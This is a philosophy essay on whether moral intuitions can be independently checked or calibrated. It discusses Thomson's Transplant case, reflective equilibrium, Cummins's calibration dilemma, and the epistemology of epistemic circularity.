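# Can Moral Intuitions Be Calibrated? The Demand for an Independent Check and the Charge of Circularity

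## What it means to calibrate a moral intuition

Moral philosophers try to state general principles that settle which acts are right or wrong. They commonly test those principles against moral intuitions, which are, roughly, judgments about right and wrong that people make without working them out from anything else. The calibration problem is a worry about whether those intuitions can themselves be checked. A chemist who doubts a thermometer can put it in something whose temperature she already knows, but it is much less clear what could be used to check a moral intuition in this way.

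The standard example is a case called Transplant. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) asks the reader to imagine being a surgeon whose transplants never fail. Five patients will die today without new organs: two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type for all of them has just come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him to donate his organs, and he refuses. May the surgeon cut him up anyway? Everyone Thomson had asked said no.

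"Everybody" here presumably means the people Thomson happened to ask. In *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013) put a version of the case to volunteers in a web study. Most of the 508 people whose answers they report rejected the transplant (421, or 82.9%), but 87 (17.1%) would have gone ahead.

### How the judgment counts against a theory

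The usual target is act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if it maximizes well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, adds details that rule out easy replies: the five will recover, nobody will find out, and the surgeon is nearly sure of all this. The argument is that if act utilitarianism is true, the surgeon does nothing wrong by operating and would do wrong by refusing. But operating is wrong, so act utilitarianism is false.

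The first premise comes from the theory plus some arithmetic. The second premise is the intuition, and its only support is that it strikes people as true. Kamm (2024) notes that nonconsequentialists, who hold that producing the greater good is sometimes wrong, have cited the case to support their view.

Some utilitarians accept that the surgeon should operate. They argue that our intuitions evolved to fit normal situations and shouldn't be trusted in one this strange. Most utilitarians change the theory instead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several rounds of changes. On the first version, one killing is worse than five deaths that involve no killing, so leaving the young man alone has the better result, which matches the intuition. But if the five are dying because somebody tried to murder them, operating would leave fewer killings in the world, and most people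 still think it wrong. On the next version, the surgeon may treat her own killings as worse, from her perspective, than killings by other people. But if she wounded the five herself, those who still think operating is wrong have to change the theory again, though many people find this case less clear.

Critics of utilitarianism treat each other's principles in the same way. The philosopher Philippa Foot, whom Thomson credits with the original puzzle, explained the surgeon case by the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die. Thomson considered a bystander who can switch a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. The bystander also faces a choice between killing one and letting five die, but it seemed to Thomson that the bystander may throw the switch, and she took this as sufficient reason to reject the principle.

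So a great deal depends on whether these judgments are accurate, but it is hard to say what would show that. In Gleichgerrcht and Young's survey, the people who would have gone ahead with the transplant scored lower on a questionnaire measure of empathic concern, meaning feelings of warmth and compassion for others. They averaged 19.9, against 24.5 for those who refused. This could be read as a mark against the 87 who would have gone ahead. A utilitarian could just as easily read it as a mark against the 421 who refused, on the grounds that sympathy for the one man on the table made them neglect the other five. To choose between those readings, we would need to know whether empathic concern makes moral judgment better or worse, and it is hard to see how to find that out without first knowing which answers were right.

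### Intuitions, considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

Philosophers disagree about what sort of mental state an intuition is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* sorts the main views. David Lewis held that intuitions are simply opinions. Peter van Inwagen suggested that some of them may be tendencies that draw a person towards a belief without making her hold it. George Bealer and others hold that an intuition is a distinct kind of conscious state, in which a claim seems true whether or not one believes it. Their best evidence is an analogy with optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Similarly, the transplant may still seem wrong to a convinced utilitarian who believes it is right. Timothy Williamson objects that he finds nothing in his own mind beyond an inclination to believe.

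The calibration problem arises on all of these views, so the definition used here does not choose among them. A person has a *moral intuition* when a moral claim seems true to her, or she judges it true, without inferring it from other claims. In both cases the output, such as "the surgeon may not operate", can be accurate or inaccurate.

The clause about inference excludes answers reached by reasoning, so a tally of yeses and noes is not yet a tally of intuitions. Some of the 87 may have found the operation intuitively permissible, while others may have found it horrible, counted the lives, and answered on that basis.

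A *considered judgment* differs from an intuition, though much of the critical literature uses the terms interchangeably. The term comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a considered judgment as one that a person makes with the ability, opportunity and desire to get it right. She is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also allowed philosophers to discard hesitant judgments. A considered judgment may result from a long chain of reasoning, so it need not be an intuition. Rettig (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, goes further and argues that Rawls's method does not involve intuitions at all. The usual verdict on the surgeon can be both an intuition and a considered judgment, because people reach it without inference and can do so calmly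 with nothing at stake.

Rawls's conditions screen the person and her circumstances, but they do not test whether her judgments are accurate. Someone can meet every condition, feel confident, and still be badly wrong. Similarly, it is useful to know that a thermometer has no cracks and is not sitting on a radiator, but its scale could still be off by ten degrees.

*Reflective equilibrium* is a method that starts from considered judgments and adjusts them and moral principles to each other until they fit together. The utilitarians and their critics discussed above were doing this. When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, the thinker has to revise or reject one of them, and nothing determines in advance which one. In the wide form that Rawls favored, the thinker also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from psychology, economics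 and elsewhere.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes reflective equilibrium as an internal test, in which we check parts of our system of beliefs against the other beliefs we hold. To avoid the danger of circularity, Norman Daniels required that the judgments supporting a background theory not be the same ones that already support the moral principle. This prevents a thinker from counting one judgment twice, but the second set of judgments may still come from moral intuition. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, likens the procedure to ordinary scientific method but objects that philosophers, unlike scientists, cannot calibrate the sources of their data.

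### What calibration involves

The term "calibration" comes from measurement. OIML's *calibration* (2022), an entry in the vocabulary of the international organization for legal metrology, defines it as establishing how a measuring system's readings relate to the corresponding known values. The definition from JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, adds a further step, using that relation to turn later readings into results.

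Take a thermometer that nobody has tested. Stand it in melting ice, which is at 0 °C, and suppose it reads 1. Hold it in the steam from water boiling at sea level, which is at 100 °C, and suppose it reads 103. So 102 degrees on its scale cover 100 real ones. If the error grows evenly in between, then

true temperature = (reading − 1) × 100/102

and a reading of 52 means 50 °C.

A thermometer that is wrong at every point between ice and steam can still be usable after calibration, because calibration can provide a correction as well as a pass or fail. Calibration requires known values, and we must be able to know them without using the thermometer, as when we see that ice is melting. Comparing the thermometer's morning and afternoon readings in the same bath would show only whether it is steady, and it could be steady while always reading three degrees high.

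Here, *calibration* means finding out how accurate a source is by comparing its outputs with values known in some other way. *Reliability*, which one hopes to find, is a source's tendency to give mostly true outputs in the conditions in which people normally use it. An *independent check* tests a source without relying on any of its outputs.

That last definition depends on what counts as the source. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* discusses an eye test, in which a doctor uses a chart and the doctor's own eyes to measure how well a patient sees. The test is independent of the patient's eyesight but not of human eyesight in general. Similarly, when a philosopher asks a colleague about Transplant, the colleague's answer is an outside check on the philosopher's intuition, but it is still a moral intuition, and the calibration problem is about moral intuitions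 as a whole.

Some of what people call intuitions are easy to check. An experienced nurse on a neonatal ward may sense that a baby has sepsis before she can say why, and laboratory tests can show how often she is right. Moral intuitions seem to have no comparable test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intuition attributes this to a lack of overlap between intuition and the senses, since we do not use our senses to discern whether the act in a hypothetical case is right. In Transplant, the senses could confirm that the young man died and the five lived, but everyone already knows those facts from the story and disagrees about whether the act was right.

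### Confidence is a separate matter

Psychologists use "calibration" in a different sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, call a person calibrated if, over the long run, the share of her statements that turn out true matches the probability she gave them. For example, 80% of the statements she calls 80% likely should be true. If only 70% are, she is overconfident, and if 95% are, she is underconfident. In the research the paper reviews, weather forecasters were well calibrated, but most other people were not, usually because they were overconfident.

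One measure they describe, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy proposed, groups a person's answers by the probability she stated and averages the squared gaps:

(1/N) × Σ nₜ(rₜ − cₜ)²

Here N is the total number of answers, rₜ is a stated probability, nₜ is the number of answers given with that probability, and cₜ is the proportion of those answers that were true. A score of zero means perfect calibration. Murphy called this quantity "reliability", but not in the sense defined above. Someone who answers "50%" to every item on a list of statements, half of them true, scores zero while showing no ability to tell true from false. Someone who is right 95% of the time when she says 80% is underconfident and scores worse, but she is far more useful as a source.

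So a philosopher could have exactly the right degree of confidence in her moral intuitions and still have poor ones. The psychologist's version of calibration is no easier to apply to ethics. To compute cₜ, the experimenter needs items whose correct answers are known or soon will be. For weather forecasts, a rain gauge provides those answers. For a hundred moral verdicts that someone holds with 80% confidence, the experimenter would have to count how many are true, which raises the original difficulty of checking moral verdicts independently.

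### The problem, and three questions inside it

Philosophers test moral theories against moral intuitions. But a source of evidence deserves trust only if someone has checked its accuracy by other means, and the only other means available for checking moral intuitions seem to be more moral intuitions.

Critics who demand an independent check on moral intuitions can easily confuse three questions: whether the intuitions are reliable, whether anyone can show that they are, and whether a person must be able to show it before an intuition can justify her in believing anything.

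A source's reliability doesn't depend on whether anyone can discover it. The thermometer had its errors before it was tested in ice. Sometimes we can learn a little about reliability without knowing the correct answers. If the transplant question has one correct answer, and the 508 people in the survey all understood the same case, then at least 87 of them got it wrong. At most 82.9% of the group answered correctly, and only 17.1% did if the minority was right. But this is one case, which philosophers picked because it poses a problem for a theory, and it would be rash to infer from it how reliable moral intuition is in general.

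Whether anyone can show that a source is reliable depends on what other evidence is available. A thermometer in a sunken ship may be accurate to a hundredth of a degree, even though nobody will ever confirm it. If the only evidence for a source comes from the source itself, an argument for trusting it is what philosophers call epistemically circular.

No amount of data about intuitions would settle what justification requires. A child who reads 20 degrees on the kitchen thermometer seems to have a good reason to think the room is at 20 degrees, even though she has never heard of calibration. Someone with a stricter standard could reply that the manufacturer checked the thermometer for her, and that her reason would be worthless otherwise.

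The argument from lack of calibration, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intuition sets it out, has two premises. The first is that we are justified in believing what a source delivers only if we have independent justification for thinking the source reliable. The second is that we have no such justification for intuitions. The conclusion is that intuitions do not justify us in believing their contents. Unlike arguments from unreliability, which the entry treats separately, this argument does not include the claim that intuitions are often false. A critic who makes that claim has to produce many intuitions that other evidence, or other intuitions, give us reason to reject. Relying on the missing check avoids the need for these examples, but the critic then has to explain why a missing check should trouble someone who has no evidence of error.

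## The argument that checked intuitions are unneeded and unchecked ones unsupported

One reason to worry about a missing check, even without evidence of error, is that a belief may need some credibility of its own before other beliefs can make it more credible. The utilitarians R. M. Hare, Peter Singer and Richard Brandt raised this objection against Rawls in the 1970s. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium sums up Hare's and Brandt's objection as "coherent fictions are still only fictions". A novel's consistency, for example, is no reason to think its characters existed.

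Singer also gave reasons to doubt the starting judgments. In a passage quoted in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification* (Fanselow, 2011), he suggested that our moral intuitions probably come from discarded religions, warped attitudes to sex and the body, or customs that once helped a group survive. Brandt made a more general demand, quoted in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments* (Cloos, 2009), that the starting judgments be credible, "and not merely initially believed", for some reason other than their coherence. His example of such a reason was that they state facts of observation.

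Without a reason of that kind, the strength of people's convictions may alone decide which beliefs they keep. On Brandt's account of reflective equilibrium, as Fanselow explains it, a person gives each belief a number for how strongly she holds it, and resolves conflicts by keeping the set of beliefs with the highest total. Suppose Anna gives 0.9 to the claim that the surgeon may not operate and 0.6 to act utilitarianism. She can't keep both, so she drops the theory. Ben gives 0.5 to the claim about the surgeon and 0.8 to the theory, so he drops the claim. Both have followed the procedure correctly, but they can't both be right about the surgeon.

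Fanselow's extreme example of this is a dogmatist who would give up any other belief to keep one favorite moral judgment, whatever the evidence against it. The usual instructions for reflective equilibrium let her keep it. Some defenders of the method reply that it corrects bad starting points, since principles and background theories may force a person to revise every judgment she began with. Fanselow thinks this reply is on the right track but would require the thinker to keep whichever belief adds most to the coherence of the whole, rather than let her choose what to revise. That requirement might deal with the dogmatist, but it wouldn't satisfy Brandt, who wanted a reason to believe the judgments apart from their coherence.

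### The reply that the demand comes too early

The best-known answer to Brandt is Norman Daniels's *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (2010), first published in 1979. Daniels tried to show how we could justify a moral theory without giving moral judgments a privileged status. He replied that the demand for credentials is premature.

He compared moral judgments with observation reports. As Fanselow reconstructs the comparison, science began with observations and no account of why anyone should trust them. People tested those observations against principles that organized and explained them, and eventually arrived at an account in which objects act on our sense organs, which send signals to the brain. That account supports our trust in observation, but nobody could have had it at the start. Similarly, moral theory might one day explain why considered judgments are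 reliable, but only after someone has developed it.

This reply has some force. If people had refused to rely on their eyes until somebody explained vision, they could never have collected the evidence for the explanation. But anyone who gives this reply must concede that no account of the reliability of moral judgments exists yet. Daniels accepted this, and Cloos quotes him as saying later that it would be good to have a satisfactory set of credentials for considered judgments.

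It also leaves open what the eventual account will be. Haji (1983), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium Theory and Moral Justification*, quotes Daniels as saying that only an acceptable moral theory will let us determine what kind of fact, "if any", a considered judgment involves. So the account might show that there are no such facts, or it might be a debunking explanation, which explains why we have the judgments without giving any reason to think them true. The psychologist Joshua Greene, for example, has argued that many moral intuitions come from emotional responses to morally irrelevant features of a situation. Fanselow points out that we can't weigh such explanations against a favorable one, because Daniels only suggested that a favorable one could exist.

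The history of observation also gives less support to moral intuitions than it seems to. Long before anyone understood the eye, astronomers could catch some of their mistakes by predicting an eclipse and then looking to see whether it happened. It is hard to name a comparable check on moral judgments available while we lack a theory of moral intuition.

Daniels had another answer to Brandt, which is hard to reconcile with this one. As Cloos reports it, Daniels argued that rightness is not a basic property of a situation in the way observable properties are. He concluded that moral judgments play a different role from observation reports and are not defective for lacking the same causal explanation. But if their roles are so different, the success of science in explaining observation gives us little reason to expect similar success in ethics.

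Defenders of Rawls could at least say that Brandt's method has the same problem. Brandt wanted people to choose moral principles on the basis of desires that had survived as much criticism as possible from facts and logic. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that society shapes our desires just as it shapes our moral judgments, and that facts and logic alone won't remove the bias. This seems a fair criticism of Brandt, but showing that our desires also lack support gives us no reason to trust our moral judgments.

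More recent defenders of reflective equilibrium have tried to narrow what they claim for it. In *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium*, Michael DePaul argues that it is the only method that leads a person to rational moral beliefs, but he doesn't guarantee that it leads to truth. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, argue that a general account of justification shouldn't have to list the trustworthy sources. They would leave that to background theories of perception, memory and intuition, which a thinker brings into the equilibrium along with everything else. This is sensible, but someone still has to produce the theory of moral intuition, and it is unclear what evidence they could use to show that intuitions are accurate.

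### The dilemma

Cummins starts from the same comparison with science and uses it against intuition. He thinks reflective equilibrium gets any authority it has from its resemblance to science, where our confidence in a theory depends partly on our confidence in the observations. If intuitions take the place of observations, we need a comparable reason to trust them.

Cummins uses Galileo's telescope to illustrate how scientists get an independent check. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, defenders of the older astronomy could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins says the right response was to point it at something whose size, shape, color and distance people already knew, and see what distortions it introduced.

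To do this for intuition, we would need a set of correct answers, and Irikefe finds four conditions on these answers in Cummins's paper. They must concern the same subject as the intuitions. They must not come from intuition. They must not come from any other source that itself needs calibrating, which excludes the intuitions of experts. Finally, they must not be answers that everyone already agrees on, because there is no point in testing someone we already know agrees with them.

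Cummins thinks that only a finished theory of the subject could meet these conditions. We might accept such a theory for its elegance, simplicity and fertility, without relying on intuition. The argument then runs:

1. We should trust a source of evidence only if we can calibrate it.
2. To calibrate intuition about a subject, we need correct answers that meet the four conditions.
3. Only a finished theory of the subject could supply those answers.
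4. So, without a finished theory, we can't calibrate intuition and shouldn't trust it.
5. With a finished theory, we could answer every question about the subject without consulting intuition.
6. So we shouldn't trust intuition before we have a finished theory, and we won't need it afterwards.

In ethics, a finished theory would give the correct verdict in every case. If somebody established act utilitarianism without using any moral intuitions, we could go back to the survey on Transplant and score the minority who would operate as right and the majority who refused as wrong. But we wouldn't need to ask any of them about the next case, since we could work out which act produces the most well-being. Without the theory, we need their intuitions but have nothing to score them against.

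The argument may pose a greater problem for ethics than Cummins's general version suggests. Ethical egoism, the theory that an act is right if and only if it is best for the person who does it, is about as simple as act utilitarianism. The obvious objection to egoism is that it would allow someone to murder her uncle for his money if she could be sure of getting away with it, and this objection is a moral intuition. If moral philosophers need intuitions to choose among simple theories, even a finished moral theory would fail the condition that the answers must not come from intuition.

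### Partial knowledge and the lunar mountains

Premise 3 is too strong as a claim about calibration in general. Calibrating the thermometer in the earlier example required only two known temperatures, and doctors could use it to measure a fever before the theory of heat was complete. Suppose we had established, without using intuition, the right answers to moral questions about promises only. We could then test people's intuitions about promises. If they did well, we might have some reason to trust their intuitions about lies, which we would still need because the partial theory wouldn't cover lies. *Intuition & Calibration* (Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues, 2012) defends this possibility, called extrapolative calibration, but concludes that philosophers currently have no good way to do it.

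Premise 5 needs care too. A physicist could in principle calculate the temperature of a bath from the boiler, the pipes and the heat lost to the room, but she would probably use a thermometer. Similarly, if act utilitarianism were true, nobody could finish the calculations it requires in most real situations, and a person whose intuitions had scored well when checked would be worth consulting when a decision was urgent. Cummins could answer that he was discussing intuition as evidence for theories, and that a finished theory needs no more evidence. That seems right, but it helps him only where the theory is finished.

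Even the telescope doesn't fit his picture very well. Irikefe quotes the philosopher Edouard Machery, who notes that people calibrated the telescope against things on earth, such as towers, and never against the mountains and craters of the moon. Galileo's opponents, such as Martin Horky, attacked his results on the ground that observations of the heavens might differ in kind from observations of towers. So even in the example that is supposed to set the standard, people tested an instrument on one part of its range and trusted it on another.

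To trust his telescope's view of the moon, Galileo needed a reason to think it was as accurate as its view of a tower. One such reason is that a lens bends light from the moon in the same way as light from a tower. We would need a similar reason to extend our trust in intuitions about promises to intuitions about Transplant. Some utilitarians deny that there is one, saying that our intuitions suit normal situations and mislead us in strange ones.

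The tower example also explains why Cummins excludes cases that everyone agrees on. Agreement about the towers made them good test objects because people could learn a tower's height by walking up to it with a measuring line, and nobody knew in advance what the telescope would show. But if everyone has the intuition that torturing a child for fun is wrong, their agreement already includes the response we were going to test. We would need something like the measuring line to show that the agreed answer is correct.

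So if we had a partial check, we would still need intuition for many questions, and Cummins is wrong to think that we could calibrate it only when we no longer needed it. But to have such a check, we would still have to find moral answers that don't depend on intuition.

### Whether eyesight would pass

Irikefe mainly objects to the condition that the answers must not come from any source that itself needs calibrating. The eye test mentioned earlier fails this condition because the optician relies on her own eyes. Somebody may have tested her eyes, but that person used eyes too, and if we go back far enough we reach somebody whose eyes nobody had tested. The condition therefore implies that nobody has ever calibrated anyone's vision. Opticians plainly do, so Irikefe concludes that the condition is too strict.

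The telescope would fail the four conditions as well. Galileo's contemporaries knew a tower's size and shape by looking and measuring, which themselves need calibrating. Irikefe grants that Cummins doesn't impose the conditions on every kind of calibration. But then he needs to explain why intuition should have to meet a standard that the telescope didn't.

Brian Weatherson, whom Irikefe quotes, argues that we can check each of our senses against the others, but that it is hard to see how to divide intuition into kinds that could check one another. Irikefe replies that touch and hearing need calibrating too, so checking sight against touch is like checking a platinum thermometer against a mercury thermometer that nobody has tested.

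I think this reply succeeds against the strict condition but gives up something useful.

The argument leaves out the support that two untested thermometers can give each other when they work in different ways. One might use the expansion of mercury as it warms, and the other the rise in platinum's electrical resistance. If the two agree to within a degree in fifty different baths, it would be a strange coincidence for both to be badly wrong by about the same amount each time. Sight and touch can likewise support each other even though nobody tested either first.

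A more reasonable condition would require only that the answers come from some source other than the one being tested. Eyesight can meet this condition because touch can check it. Moral intuition still seems not to, unless we can learn some moral truths without intuition. Perception as a whole may not meet it either. Irikefe makes this point against people who cite measuring instruments, working machines and successful medicine, since we rely on our senses to read the instruments and to see that the patient has recovered.

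### The further claim about tacit theories

Cummins also says, in a sentence that Irikefe quotes, that intuitions most plausibly derive from "tacit theories that are very likely to be inaccurate". A tacit theory is a set of assumptions that guide someone's judgments but that she can't state. For instance, a person might reject the transplant because she has absorbed the rule that doctors never harm their patients.

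The claim that our moral intuitions come from poor tacit theories is different from the claim that we can't calibrate them, and neither implies the other. Intuitions might be accurate even though nobody could ever confirm it, like the thermometer in the sunken ship. They might also come from poor tacit theories that we could detect and correct. The claim about tacit theories is a charge of actual error, so it needs its own evidence, which is harder to get without a check. To show that the assumptions behind our moral intuitions are inaccurate, Cummins would need to know something about which moral claims are true.

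He could argue from other subjects, where we can test people's untrained assumptions and often find them wrong. Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, gives a reason for caution. Research in other areas suggests that gut feelings become less reliable in situations unlike those that formed them, so we might trust a mountain guide's hunches on the mountain but not in the Australian bush. We can check whether the guide was right about the weather, but Tersman doubts that we have independent access to the truth of moral judgments, so it is hard to tell whether the same pattern holds in ethics.

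Cummins thinks that philosophers can always explain intuitions away because of where intuitions come from. A utilitarian can say that the people who refused to operate were following a crude rule about doctors, and defenders of those people can say that the others were following a crude rule about counting lives. Without an independent check, neither side can show that its own intuitions are free of the problem. But the fact that both sides face the same difficulty gives us no reason to think that both are probably wrong.

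### The argument that the critics share

Irikefe finds a common argument in Cummins, in Weinberg and colleagues, and in Avner Baz, who works in ordinary language philosophy, a tradition that studies how people use words in everyday life. It has three premises:

1. We cannot calibrate philosophical intuitions.
2. If we cannot calibrate them, we cannot rule out that features of our own minds have deeply distorted the theories we base on them.
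3. To have much of the knowledge that philosophers claim to get from judgments about cases, we must be able to rule this out.

The conclusion is that we can't have much of that knowledge. The distortions include a philosopher's existing commitments, the wording of a case, and the order in which people read several cases. The critics hold different versions of the first premise, and Weinberg and colleagues say only that no good method is available now.

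Baz has his own reason to think judgments about invented cases lack a check. In everyday life, if I tell you that a colleague knows a meeting has moved, you may rely on her to turn up at the new time and complain to me if she doesn't. If you give the wrong answer about a character in a philosopher's story, the worst that can happen is that other philosophers disagree. He extends the point to moral philosophers who apply words such as "ought" to cases.

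Irikefe replies that everyday consequences don't reliably keep people accurate. In one survey, researchers showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the photograph that was clearly half empty, compared with 3% of people who hadn't voted. They got it wrong even though the question mattered to them and the evidence was in front of them. This counts against treating consequences as a guarantee of competence. But we know those voters were wrong because anyone can look at the photographs and count, and nobody has found a similar check for intuitions about Transplant.

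His other evidence is a 2015 study by Guy Kahane and colleagues, in which people responded to four dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People who endorsed the sacrifices also tended to be more lenient about business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive padding his expenses by about $3,000 a year, though the correlation was a modest 0.25. Irikefe takes this to show that responses to invented cases can be connected with the rest of life. But the business items were also descriptions on a questionnaire, so the study compared some moral judgments with others. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show which judgments were accurate.

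Irikefe rejects the first premise and thinks philosophers can already calibrate intuitions by the extrapolative method. The third premise instead concerns what knowledge requires. The same standard would imply that someone who reads an accurate but untested thermometer doesn't know the temperature. The story of Galileo's telescope gives us a good reason to test instruments when we can, but it doesn't show that we learn nothing from an accurate instrument until someone has tested it.

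## Whether a source must be known reliable before it can justify

The calibration argument depends on the general principle that a source must be known to be reliable before it can justify a belief. On this principle, someone can't learn the temperature from an accurate thermometer that hasn't been tested. If the principle is false, we might still be justified in relying on our moral intuitions even if critics proved that nobody has ever checked them.

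The best-known version of this requirement is the KR principle, which Stewart Cohen stated in 2002. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* formulates it as the claim that a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. The principle applies to eyesight and memory as well as moral intuition.

The main argument for KR is that without it, knowledge is too easy to get. McBride (2017) discusses the standard example in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*. A table looks red to you, so you conclude that it is red. If it is red, it isn't a white table with red lights shining on it. So you conclude that it isn't a white table under red lights, although all you did was look, and such a table would have looked the same.

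A moral case can go the same way. The transplant seems wrong to Anna. If intuition can give her knowledge before she knows anything about its reliability, she may know that the transplant is wrong and can then deduce, with no evidence beyond the intuition itself, that her intuition hasn't misled her in this case.

Even so, many epistemologists reject KR. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, a chapter of the same book by McBride, names nine of them, including William Alston, Alvin Goldman and James Pryor.

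### Knowing it first, or knowing it at the same time

KR doesn't require either piece of knowledge to come first. Coherentists think that knowledge appears all at once, when a person's beliefs fit together well enough. On their view, someone could come to know at the same moment that the stove is hot and that her senses are reliable, which would satisfy KR. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Van Cleve objects that her reasoning may be exactly what it would have been without KR. She still infers from what she sees and feels that her senses are reliable, and the coherentist has only changed the moment at which her beliefs become knowledge.

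KR rules this out only if it also requires a person to know that a source is reliable before she learns anything from it, and independently of what she learns from it.

The calibration argument needs the strengthened principle. Its first premise is about justification rather than knowledge, but it too requires *independent* justification for thinking a source reliable. Under the weaker principle, moral philosophers could develop the account Daniels hoped for, of why considered judgments are reliable, together with the moral theory it belongs to. They could then meet the weaker requirement in time by continuing to do moral philosophy, and the critics think that they can't. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's case against moral intuitionism starts from evidence of bias and disagreement. According to *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?*, he also holds that our moral beliefs are unjustified if we have no reason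 to think any of them reliably formed.

Some philosophers defend the weaker principle for its own sake. In *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, Steup (2019) argues that perceptual knowledge and knowledge that perception is reliable require each other at any given time, and that this is harmless as long as neither has to come first. He later compared them to the clownfish and the sea anemone, which plainly both exist even though each depends on the other.

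Michael Bergmann disagrees. His *Précis of Radical Skepticism and Epistemic Intuition* (2025) holds that our ordinary perceptual beliefs are justified even though we have no good argument from which to infer them. In his reply to Steup, he says that removing the order in time doesn't help. Nobody could bring herself into existence, even if the causing and the coming into existence were simultaneous. The fish and the anemone are different, because today's anemones depended on earlier fish, which depended on still earlier anemones, and no creature depended on something that already depended on it.

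As a repair, Bergmann suggests that perception might give beliefs a little justification before we have any evidence that it is reliable. We could use those beliefs to get some evidence of its reliability, which would strengthen later beliefs, and then repeat the process. This seems workable, but it means giving up KR's counterpart for justification, because a source would then justify something before anyone had evidence in its favor. A defender of moral intuition could make the same proposal about intuition.

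### The problem of the criterion

The strengthened principle leads to a very old skeptical argument, the problem of the criterion, which goes back to the Pyrrhonian skeptics of the ancient world. It combines the principle with a claim about how we find out that a source is reliable:

1. We can know that a belief from a source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some of the beliefs it gives us are true.

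Suppose you see a cup on the table. Before you can know by sight that it is there, you have to know that your sight is reliable, and to know that, you have to know that some of the things you seem to see are really there. You could reach out and touch the cup, but touch can't give you knowledge until you know that it is reliable, which requires knowing that some of the things you seem to feel are really there. Perhaps you remember that your sense of touch has been right before, but then you need to know that your memory is reliable.

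You have a limited number of sources, so eventually you must either stop at one whose reliability you don't know, which therefore gives you no knowledge, or go back to one you have already used. If you go back to sight, you need to know that sight is reliable before you can know that it is reliable, which is impossible. So nobody knows that there is a cup on the table.

This argument doesn't depend on anything specific to sight or ethics, so a critic who uses the strengthened principle against moral intuition must also give up Galileo's telescope as a source of justification. The critic could apply the principle only to intuition, but Huemer (2007), in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, thinks that anyone who counts some ways of seeming true as evidence and not others has to explain the difference.

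The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that we know directly, by common sense, that our faculties are reliable, so we don't need to infer it from particular successes. This would let us keep the requirement that a source be known to be reliable before it can justify a belief. But common sense is also a source, so under that requirement we can't first learn from common sense that common sense is reliable. And if we exempt it, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we seem to make knowledge even easier to get. We wouldn't trust a guru because his past statements were true if we had only his word that they were. It would be even odder to trust him because he says he is reliable.

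### Four views of an unchecked intuition

Most epistemologists would reject the strengthened principle rather than deny that we know about cups. They disagree about what should replace it, and some of their proposals are more favorable than others to unchecked moral intuitions.

Reliabilists such as Alston hold that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a sufficiently reliable source. The person needn't know that the source is reliable, or have any opinion about it. So if moral intuition is reliable, the people who intuitively reject the transplant are justified, and no calibration is necessary. The people who would operate may be justified too, if their verdict came from the same process, since a reliable process can sometimes go wrong. If moral intuition is unreliable, neither group is justified, however certain they feel. On this view, moral intuition can justify beliefs even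 if nobody has checked it, but reliabilism gives no reason to think that anybody's moral beliefs are in fact justified. Critics also object that reliabilism apparently allows a driver to learn that her fuel gauge works just by reading it.

Other philosophers, including Huemer, start with how things seem. His principle, phenomenal conservatism, is that if something seems true to a person, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it, unless she has a *defeater*, a reason that removes or weakens the justification. He applies this to the senses, memory, introspection and intuition. On his view, if the transplant seems wrong to one person and permissible to another, and neither has a defeater, each has some justification for her belief, even though they can't both be right.

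Huemer's basic principle may sound too generous, especially towards snap judgments. He accepts that a careless intuition usually gives poor justification, but says this is because we have learned that carelessness leads to mistakes. If we had found that people judged worse the longer they thought, we would have reason to prefer snap judgments. So he doesn't need to build a rule about care into the principle. By the same reasoning, on his view, a bad result from a calibration check would count against an intuition, but the mere lack of a check wouldn't.

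Laurence BonJour and Richard Fumerton think that justification requires something more from the believer's own point of view. BonJour's best-known example, from the 1980s, is Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that anyone has such a power. One day it leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is irrational because, as far as Norman can tell, it could only be true by accident. Someone to whom the transplant seems wrong, and who has no idea whether such impressions have anything to do with moral truth, seems to be in much the same position.

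BonJour, however, asks less of intuition than of clairvoyance. As Huemer describes his view, an intuition can justify a belief if it follows reasonably careful thought and the claim strikes the person as one that has to be true. BonJour doubts that sensory experience can justify beliefs so directly. If moral intuitions count as rational insights, the verdict on Transplant might well pass his test, since many people would say that operating *couldn't* have been right given the facts of the story. Moral intuition would then have an advantage over eyesight, which the calibration critics did not intend. Huemer objects that neither condition favors intuition, because one can look carefully as well as think carefully, and because seeming necessary is only another way of seeming true.

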